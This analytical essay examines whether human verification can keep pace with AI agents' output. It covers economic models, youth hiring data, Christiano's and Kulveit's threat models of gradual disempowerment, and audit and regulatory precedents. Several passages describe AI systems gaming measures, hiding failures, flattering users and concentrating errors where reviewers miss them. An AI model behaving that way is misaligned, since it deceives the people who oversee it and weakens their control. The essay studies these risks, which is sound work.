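Catalini and colleagues call the gap between what AI can produce and what people can verify "structurally destined to widen". They argue that computing power can grow without an obvious limit, while verification depends on human time and slowly acquired experience. MIT Sloan's account of the paper gives the example of code review, where systems produce more code than people can read line by line, and the code often ships anyway.

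Part of this claim is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues class automated checks, such as running a set of software tests, as execution rather than verification. Verification then covers only the checks that still need human judgement, so it necessarily depends on humans. But an overseer wants to know whether the work is sound, and she can find out by using an automated test that the agent didn't write. Sumner relied mainly on such tests when he accepted the Bun port.

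The feedback delay often has little to do with human biology. Sometimes it comes from the world itself. Nobody can learn a drug's ten-year side effects in ten minutes, however clever the checker or the software. In other cases, the delay exists only because nobody has built the means to look sooner, and tools can shorten it a great deal.

Catalini and colleagues discuss such tools at length, calling for better ways to observe what agents do and for cryptographic records that show which model produced a result and from what data. They also describe "easy verification", where checking an answer takes far less work than producing or understanding it, as with a mathematical proof or the predicted shape of a protein. Their example of the opposite is thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects.

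Catalini and colleagues' forecast of a widening gap therefore depends on how fast the costs of automation and verification fall. Their core model assumes that computing power reduces the cost of automation but not the cost of verification, and the widening gap follows from that assumption. If computing power also shortened the feedback delay, the verifiable share could keep pace. They also consider firms that use AI to check AI. In that case, the cost of checking falls with the cost of computing, but they add a penalty for mistakes that the two systems share. The outcome depends on the size of this penalty, which they assume is large but do not estimate.

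The core model also treats verification as all or nothing, while real overseers often check part of the work. A firm that reads a random tenth of its agents' output learns something about the rest. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to turn to sampling as agents' output grows, but their main equations do not include it.

### A model without data

Economists calibrate a model by choosing its numbers to match observations, so that they can estimate how large an effect is and when it will arrive. Catalini and colleagues have not calibrated their core model. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and draw their diagrams with illustrative values. In one diagram, institutions step up their oversight when the gap reaches 0.40, a value that was not measured. Calibration would require data on feedback delays and verification budgets for a large sample of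 tasks, and a count of the tasks that agents can do but humans cannot affordably verify. Without those data, the model shows how verification could fall behind, but not whether it is falling behind now or how fast.

At least one of the model's conclusions reverses under one of the paper's own assumptions. The Missing Junior Loop relies on verification getting more expensive as experience declines, which follows from the cost formula if wages stay fixed. In a later section, Catalini and colleagues suppose that experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If doubling an expert's experience halves the time she needs but nearly triples her wage, verifying a task costs about 40% more. A loss of experience would then make verification cheaper, and the Missing Junior Loop would not reduce the verifiable share. The conflict arises because one symbol stands for both an individual's experience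 and the economy's total stock of it. A shortage of experts should raise the wages of those who remain, so the original conclusion may well survive, but showing this would require rewriting the equations.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raises a broader doubt about the theory in *Import AI 447*. He takes the paper's main argument seriously and calls it fun, but asks whether parts of it are "theory slop". The economic theory sections read to him like AI-generated text included more for show than to support the argument, though he says he has no real way to know. Catalini and colleagues thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for work on the manuscript, and say that they themselves supplied the "intent and verification". Whether an equation is right doesn't depend on who drafted it, so the problem with wages and experience, which a reader can confirm with a few lines of algebra, is a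 better reason for caution.

### Whether firms are hiring fewer beginners

Hiring data offer a partial test of the Missing Junior Loop. If Catalini and colleagues are right, firms that can give routine work to AI should hire fewer beginners while keeping their experienced staff.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found roughly this pattern in monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work instead of helping people do it, and they remained when the study left out technology firms and jobs that people can do from home. Catalini and colleagues cite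 these findings as direct evidence for their mechanism.

The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* extends the data to June 2026. According to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the gap between young workers in highly exposed occupations and their less exposed peers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. These figures use a simpler, descriptive measure, so they don't continue the series that produced the 16%. The gap came mainly from firms hiring less, and the latest figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no broad economy-wide job loss.

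The revision also gives more reasons for doubt. As 冷眸 reports, the gap narrows once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in some national surveys. Results that control for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model, which matters most because the original 16% estimate used such a control.

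Other studies appear to contradict the finding because they measured something different. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used a US household survey to examine unemployment from June to August 2026. They found no significant rise among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when they included people who said they wanted a job but did not qualify as unemployed, but that broader rate showed no significant rise either.

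Unemployment is a poor test of the Missing Junior Loop, however, because a computer science graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a shop is employed but isn't learning to judge code. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, suggests that this is happening. Among new graduates from the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

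In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found no detectable effect on employment in 321 occupations up to 2025, but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth where people used AI most. Their employment result is compatible with the payroll data, because comparing whole occupations could hide a fall in employment among the youngest workers. Their wage result fits those data less well, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that firms had adjusted mainly through employment and not pay.

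The largest numbers come from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* attributes the shortfall to firms not hiring, not to layoffs.

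They also caution that AI may not explain all of the decline. Interest rates rose, and firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic later cut back. The timing supports these explanations for at least the start of the decline, because in April 2023 ChatGPT was less than six months old and few firms could have handed a junior employee's whole job to an AI.

The report's figures on job postings are more directly about beginners. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the economy as a whole, the share barely changed. A general slowdown would not obviously explain that difference, though the industries that use AI most may also be the ones that overhired in 2021 and 2022. The fall is modest. An industry where 20% of postings were for beginners would now have between 18.4% and 19.4%.

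Together, the studies make it fairly likely that fewer young people are entering the occupations most exposed to AI, but they don't establish how much of the decline AI caused. Whether expertise will suffer depends on what the remaining beginners do and who pays for their training. Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* that entry-level jobs carried a hidden subsidy for training, which AI has now cut. Without using equations, he describes much the same process as Catalini and colleagues.

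Beginners' jobs may also be changing in ways that preserve some of the learning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, reports that employers now ask for more senior skills in entry-level roles. If those skills include supervising agents, new staff who know enough to be hired could practise verification from their first week. Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *The Expertise Upheaval*, find that AI helps people master some roles faster but removes the entry-level jobs that lead to others.

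None of these studies measures whether anyone has become worse at checking work, and it is probably too early for a drop in the hiring of beginners to have had that effect. People who would have started work in 2024 would have only two years' experience by now, and firms still employ the senior staff who trained before agents arrived. In the numerical example, routine work fell by 60% all at once, and verification still stayed within budget for 11 years. If overseers are struggling to verify agents' work in 2026, the volume of that work is a more likely cause than a shortage of trained people.

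## Theory: competition, institutions and whether the process corrects itself

A manager could accept everything Catalini and colleagues say about unverified work and still give agents more work than her staff can check, because her competitors do. Suppose two software firms start out the same size, and everyone at both understands the risk. One has people verify whatever its agents produce and grows by 5% a year. The other skips most of the checks, charges less and grows by 15%. After ten years, the careful firm's share of their combined sales has fallen from 50% to 29%, and after twenty years to 14%.

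If faults slowed the second firm's growth by more than ten percentage points, the careful firm would grow faster instead. So competition works against verification only when much of the damage from unverified work comes late or falls on others.

### When reports of success drift from the truth

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explains in *What failure looks like* (2019) why such damage might stay hidden. Someone who wants a man called Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't work that way, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. The argument then has five steps:

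1. Trial and error can achieve almost any goal that someone can measure quickly.
2. Much of what people want is hard to measure, so they often measure a stand-in, such as reported crimes instead of actual crimes.
3. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, but does less for goals that are hard to measure.
4. Organisations therefore pursue the stand-ins harder, until the stand-ins come apart from the real goals.
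5. People repair the measures for a while. Eventually the system becomes too complex for them, so they delegate the repairs as well, and judge those by something measurable too.

Christiano concludes that reported success would keep rising while people gradually lost the ability to tell whether life was improving and to change course if it wasn't. In one of his examples, police forces reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and coercing citizens.

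The fourth step is open to doubt, because searching harder for high scores usually finds better options as well as luckier ones. Suppose a city scores policing strategies, and each score is the strategy's real benefit plus an independent error. Both follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the city tries 10 strategies and adopts the top scorer, the winning score will average about 22 points, of which 11 are real benefit. If it tries 1,000, the winning score will average about 46 points, of which 23 are real. The larger search makes the score overstate the benefit by more, but it also roughly doubles the real benefit.

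Now suppose one strategy in 500 does nothing for safety but scores 60 points because it discourages people from reporting crimes. A search of 10 strategies has a 2% chance of including such a strategy, and a search of 1,000 has an 86% chance. If the larger search includes one, it will nearly always win. Searching 1,000 strategies instead of 10 now raises the average winning score from about 23 to 58 but lowers the average real benefit from about 11 to 3.

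Christiano's argument therefore holds only if some strategies corrupt the measure and overseers fail to spot them. Noisy measures alone are not enough. In this example, an overseer who compared reported crimes with hospital admissions would probably spot the corruption. Christiano answers this in the fifth step. He argues that once there are enough measures with enough loopholes, finding the loopholes also becomes a job for AI, and people have to judge how well it does that job.

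He offers this as a picture of what happens if researchers fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, his 2021 version, assumes both that this problem is harder and that society handles AI more competently than he expects.

Some evidence for the third step comes from researchers who expect AI to change society more slowly than its capabilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. But they report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading agents, so people in that field can still recognise poor work. Christiano's argument would be seriously weakened if developers optimised agents much harder and independent judges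 found that the work improved as fast as the scores.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about economies, states and cultures. Its first premise is that these systems serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so those in charge have a reason to keep the population educated and willing to cooperate.

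The second premise is that AI can take over these roles and that competition will push firms and governments to let it. Firms that kept strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that dropped it, and states face similar pressure from other states. The third premise is that trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying, and a state that supports its citizens out of AI profits gains leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose influence over all three systems, even if every AI does what its operator asks.

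They support the first premise with the example of rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and rely less on taxes. Their citizens take less part in politics, and their rulers can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. However, Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so institutions that developed while a state needed its people can survive after that need has gone.

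Most of this argument would hold even if every agent's report were true. Accurate reports would not give a clerk back the job she lost to software, and a government can ignore voters even when they know exactly what it is doing. Verification matters to a narrower part of the argument, which concerns oversight. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely, and they think human review of AI decisions in government may itself depend on more AI.

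They also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. This could bring forward the shortage of experts that Catalini and colleagues predict, since people might stop training as checkers before agents have learned the work.

Competitive pressure could also build before agents work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working without AI will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Such teams could win on efficiency even if their work reflected human values less well.

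Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. Those figures would measure how far delegation had gone, but not whether competition had caused it. Comparing firms in the same industry would be a better test. If firms that kept strict human oversight grew as fast for several years as firms that dropped it, the premise that competition drives delegation would look wrong.

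In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts the wider conclusion. He argues that even if human labour becomes worthless, some people will still own capital, and AI can invest it for them. He therefore thinks extreme concentration of power among humans is more likely than everyone losing power. He also argues that if researchers solve alignment, the leaders of powerful states and companies will have truthful AI advisers to warn them before they lose control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

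Davidson may be right about who ends up with power, but owners still need a way to verify what even truthful AI advisers tell them. If an owner's AI adviser assures her that her other AI systems serve her interests, that is another report from an AI, and she needs independent grounds for believing it. Davidson accepts that the danger is much greater if alignment fails. He also sketches a world in which most people choose AIs that flatter them and play down the risks.

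Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. When technology threatens people, they organise against it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters have used strikes and collective bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, because their institutions differ.

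Christiano predicts that countries which hold back will lose ground to those that don't, as do Kulveit and colleagues. This is plausible, but a country could restrict unverified AI in power stations and hospitals without restricting it everywhere. Resistance may not protect verification, though. A union that wins a rule requiring human approval has saved a job, but the rule preserves oversight only if the approver has time to look at the work.

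### Buyers who punish bad work

Markets might correct the problem without protests, because customers leave suppliers whose products fail. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a hospital software company, that did well in internal validation but badly in hospitals. Sepsis develops quickly and hospitals record who gets it, so a buyer can find out fairly soon that such a tool doesn't work.

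The penalty for bad work shrinks when faults are slow to appear or hard to trace. In the online shop example with a 4% fault rate, reading a change cost $60 and prevented an average of $100 in losses. Suppose an outside agency makes the changes and loses $5,000 of business for every fault that customers trace to it. The agency will read the changes if customers trace every fault, but not if they trace fewer than 60%.

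Delay has a similar effect. If the agency discounts future losses by 10% a year, a $5,000 loss seven years away counts as about $2,570 today. Skipping the reading then costs about $51 per change, which is less than the cost of reading, even if customers eventually trace every fault.

Buyers are therefore likely to punish a supplier for a broken checkout page, but not for a security flaw that stays hidden for years. The case that markets correct themselves would be stronger if suppliers regularly lost customers over faults that were slow to appear, or if buyers paid extra for independently verified work before a scandal prompted them to.

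### Experts whom nobody can check

People have always relied on work they couldn't check. The philosopher John Hardwig opens *Epistemic dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that this is rational, because nobody has the time or ability to gather the evidence for everything, and someone who insisted on doing so would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. By the same reasoning, it may be sensible to rely on an agent that knows more than its overseer.

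In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi (2007) disputes Hardwig's claim that people who trust experts have no evidence. If a patient has good reason to think her doctor has good reasons for a claim, she has evidence for that claim. On this view, an overseer can be justified in accepting an agent's work without understanding it, but she needs good grounds for trusting the agent.

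With human experts, many of those grounds come from other people. A rival can gain by exposing a mistake, a bad reputation drives clients away, and a negligent doctor may have to pay damages. A patient can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere. These checks don't always work, but they give experts a reason to be careful even when the patient can't judge the treatment.

A second copy of the same AI model is a poor substitute for a rival expert. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns AI systems that do safety research, warns that shared training and data may make these systems' errors more correlated than humans' errors. It adds that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

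Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, fewer than 1% of faults get past all three. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, about 10% get past all three, and adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would not reduce that below 10%.

Reputation and liability carry over better from human experts to AI agents, because they can apply to the company that sells the agent. But an update can change how the agent behaves, so the model customers learned to trust may not be the one they are using. The comparison with human experts would be more reassuring if tests showed that models from competing companies made the same mistakes no more often than human experts do.

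### Organisations that change slowly

Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They think existing institutions provide stability but also need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

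A clinical trial is a form of verification that doesn't rely on the drug developer's word. Competition can't easily remove this check, because a company can't sell a drug without it. The argument from slow change is strongest in fields like this, where the law requires verification. Most software has no such requirement and can change quickly. Sumner's agents translated half a million lines in eleven days.

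In other fields, organisations may be slow to adopt agents for reasons unrelated to verification, such as old computer systems or long purchasing procedures. The delay gives them time to prepare, but they may still stop checking the agents' work after adopting them.

Kapoor and colleagues don't want to preserve every bottleneck, and they ask how drug testing could become faster and more efficient. Such reforms would help if they made verification easier, but they could do harm if they removed it. Researchers could test whether organisations are keeping control by measuring the share of agents' output that people verify in places where agents are already established. If that share held steady as output grew, it would support Kapoor and colleagues' view. A sharp fall would suggest that slow adoption had only postponed the problem.

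### What would make it hard to go back

Davidson argues that people can respond to gradual disempowerment as it happens, when they will understand it better than they do now. That requires them to notice the problem while they can still fix it. Christiano warns that there may be no clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He adds that if people deal promptly with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alert them to a larger danger.

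*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. The second condition also helps in judging a single organisation. A firm that can't verify its agents' work today could still recover if it were able to hire and train the right people within two years.

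Losing staff would make that harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a future in which people have lost the skills to take back control, and infrastructure depends so heavily on AI that removing it would risk collapse. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, argues that delegation erodes human abilities until people can no longer contest decisions, which makes the loss irreversible. The erosion is plausible, but it may not be permanent, because people can relearn skills. Relearning them would take much longer if everyone able to teach them had already retired.

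Newcomers also need records to learn from. A new reviewer can reconstruct what the agents did and check old work if the firm keeps action records, specifications and independent tests. Otherwise the reviewer may have to rely on the agents' explanations, for example when the firm deletes the logs after a month and nobody has written down why the system works as it does. Sumner's team still had the old version of Bun to compare with the new one, and tests that predated the translation.

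A firm with enough staff and good records might still be unable to verify its agents' work without falling behind rivals that don't slow down. Jedlička notes that organisations often get locked into a technology because of sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others, even when the technology isn't superior. A common rule can make verification feasible, because no firm then loses ground to its rivals by complying. Britain used a common rule in 1846, when the Gauge Act settled a dispute between railways that used different track widths.

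Kulveit and colleagues expect rules limiting AI to be mainly a stopgap, because the more profit a rule costs, the stronger the incentive to evade it. Countries that refuse to adopt such rules may also become richer and more powerful. Davidson is more hopeful, because only a few companies and states lead in AI and they deal with one another repeatedly. But to cooperate, they would need to be able to verify that the others were keeping to the agreement.

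An organisation can test whether it could still go back to working without agents by having its staff run and verify one process themselves for a month. If organisations that had relied on agents for years could regularly do this at a bearable cost, the claim that delegation is irreversible would be much weaker. A failed trial would show whether an organisation lacked people, records or money, while it still had time to act.

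## Precedents: institutions that relied on reports from those they oversaw

Long before AI agents existed, regulators and courts relied on reports they couldn't easily verify. Four cases show how this can go wrong: pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, German banks' estimates of their own risk, the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, and the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system. They are not a fair sample, because researchers and public inquiries pay most attention to arrangements that have failed. In Gujarat, researchers also tested a different arrangement in a randomised trial, so that case offers evidence of cause and effect.

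### Auditors whom the polluter pays

Gujarat's pollution control board oversees about 20,000 industrial plants. The state's High Court thought inspections were failing, so in 1996 it ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to also submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board.

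Hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, although the rules looked strict. An audit team could take on no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about $800. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable, and the board's review of them was mostly a formality.

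Working with the board, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and put a random half of them under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
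4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants still under the old rules. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with what was in the air and water under both systems.

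Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

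Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came at least partly from changing the firms' incentives to be accurate, not just from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants also polluted less under the new rules, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the drop at 28%. The size of this effect is less certain than the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

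Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The way the board penalized plants probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. So better reports mainly changed the behavior of plants that had reason to expect a serious penalty.

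Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and only at plants under the new rules, which suggests the bonus helped. The parts probably depend on one another. An auditor who gets a higher fee but isn't checked can pocket the extra money, and one who is checked but still needs the plant to rehire him has a reason to stay lenient. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the package's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

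In 2015 the board reformed audits across the state, and its software now assigns auditors at random. India adopted national audit rules in 2025 that also assign auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that those rules leave payment to later government guidelines, so they don't settle whether plants will pay their auditors directly. A two-year trial also doesn't show that accurate reporting will last. Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who check the auditors could eventually start colluding with them.

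### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank must fund part of its lending with its owners' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Riskier loans require more capital. Regulators used to set the requirement for each broad type of loan, but the international Basel II rules let banks use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A bank that reports a lower risk can hold less capital, which usually makes lending more profitable for its owners.

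Germany introduced this approach in stages, so *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under the banks' models with loans under the older rules. It found that banks systematically underreported risk. In a working-paper version of the study, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. If a bank had predicted 100 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, an error of that size would mean 150 to 200 actual defaults.

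Loans that banks made under their own models defaulted more often and lost more money than loans under the older rules, yet banks had to hold less capital against them. Honest mistakes are unlikely to explain all of this. Banks that gained more from underreporting risk did it more, and banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under the models, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier. The banks were not randomly assigned to the new rules, so the study is weaker evidence of causation than the Gujarat trial, but it includes a real comparison, which the Boeing and Horizon cases lack.

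Supervisors can check a bank's estimates against the defaults that follow, but this takes time. Suppose a bank predicts that 1% of 1,000 borrowers will default in a year when the true risk is 1.5%. The supervisor expects 10 defaults and sees 15. Even if the bank's estimate were right, 15 or more defaults would occur by chance about one year in twelve, so a single year's results are only weak evidence that the estimate was wrong. Defaults also rise together in a recession, which gives the bank another explanation. By the time the supervisor has several years of results, the bank may have replaced the model.

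The next set of international rules, Basel III, kept the banks' models and added complexity to fix their weaknesses, as Behn and colleagues note in a research brief for the Cato Institute. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes these rules, also agreed on a floor. A bank that uses its own models must now treat its assets as at least 72.5% as risky as they are under the standard formulas. This limits how much a bank can gain by underreporting but doesn't make its estimates more accurate.

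In *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), Behn and colleagues see advantages in simpler rules such as a leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and ignores the bank's own estimates of risk. But a leverage ratio treats a safe mortgage and a risky business loan alike, so it can encourage banks to take on more risk. A regulator may have to choose between a detailed report from someone with a reason to distort it and a crude measure that person can't easily manipulate.

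### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

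The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives summarized its findings in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). It blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Good Morning America, the committee concluded that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty, to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

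That classification influenced how closely the FAA looked at the system. An overseer who checks only what a report marks as important is still relying on the report, however thorough her checks are. The online shop's programmer would have the same problem if she read only the changes that the agent described as risky.

FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, which also describes Boeing's influence over the agency's oversight. In banking, Behn and colleagues likewise find that a greater distance between banks and supervisors leaves banks less room to exploit their models.

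Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond faster than tests had shown. Yet Boeing and the FAA judged that the certification had followed the rules. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, complained that the aircraft "was compliant and people died", as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* reports.

The inquiry explains how the FAA approved a dangerous design, but it can't show how often delegation fails or whether FAA staff would have caught the fault if they had done all the work themselves. Delegation is routine in aircraft certification, and most of the resulting aircraft are safe. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* notes that Democratic staff wrote the committee's report. FAA head Stephen Dickson denied that the system was broken but agreed that it could improve.

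The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors instead of using one. The following month Congress passed a law that still lets manufacturers' employees act on the FAA's behalf, but gives the FAA a say in which employees do so and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. These changes made it harder for a manufacturer to control what the FAA learns.

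### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Sub-postmasters run local post offices under contract with the Post Office. From 1999 they had to use the accounting system Horizon, which sometimes showed shortfalls in a branch's accounts. The Post Office treated these shortfalls as real losses and prosecuted many sub-postmasters itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 convictions in the previous 11 years.

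The rise should have made the Post Office suspicious, because Horizon could have been either exposing thefts that nobody had noticed before or producing shortfalls that didn't exist. In 2019 a High Court judge found that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. A public inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Post Office's leaders should have realised that Horizon had faults, but kept pretending that its figures were never wrong while they prosecuted sub-postmasters (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

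Even a very reliable system can produce mostly false accusations if real thefts are rare. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software wrongly shows a serious shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If there are also eight real thefts a year, 60% of the shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time. A court therefore needs to know what share of shortfalls are genuine, which it can't work out from the system's overall accuracy alone.

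Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, English law required a party relying on a computer's records to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the records' accuracy. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* describes a 1995 letter in which the Post Office told the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, that it would find it difficult to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing section 69, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

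Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution must prove that the computer was reliable. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* describes the threshold for a challenge as low in principle, but Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains that sub-postmasters who blamed Horizon could not show that it was at fault. They saw the figures on their own screens, while the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the technical records that might have revealed the errors.

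It isn't clear how many convictions the presumption caused. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on the Post Office Scandal website, notes that its writer knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. It could still have mattered, because prosecutors may not bother to prove something that a court already assumes. Horizon illustrates how people can come to rely on a computer's records, but it doesn't show how much the change in the law contributed.

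Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024, but it has not decided what should replace the presumption. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on this in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The ministry envisages that any reform would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. It stopped taking responses in April 2025 and promised to publish a summary. In September 2026 its page still showed no outcome, and the presumption appeared to remain in force.

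### Who pays, who holds the records and who can disagree

| Case | Who paid for the report | Who held the evidence behind it | Who had the skill to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution audits | The plant | The plant and its auditor, though others could measure again | Engineering colleges |
| Bank risk models | The bank | The bank, until defaults revealed the error | Supervisors, given several years of results |
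| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA's technical experts |
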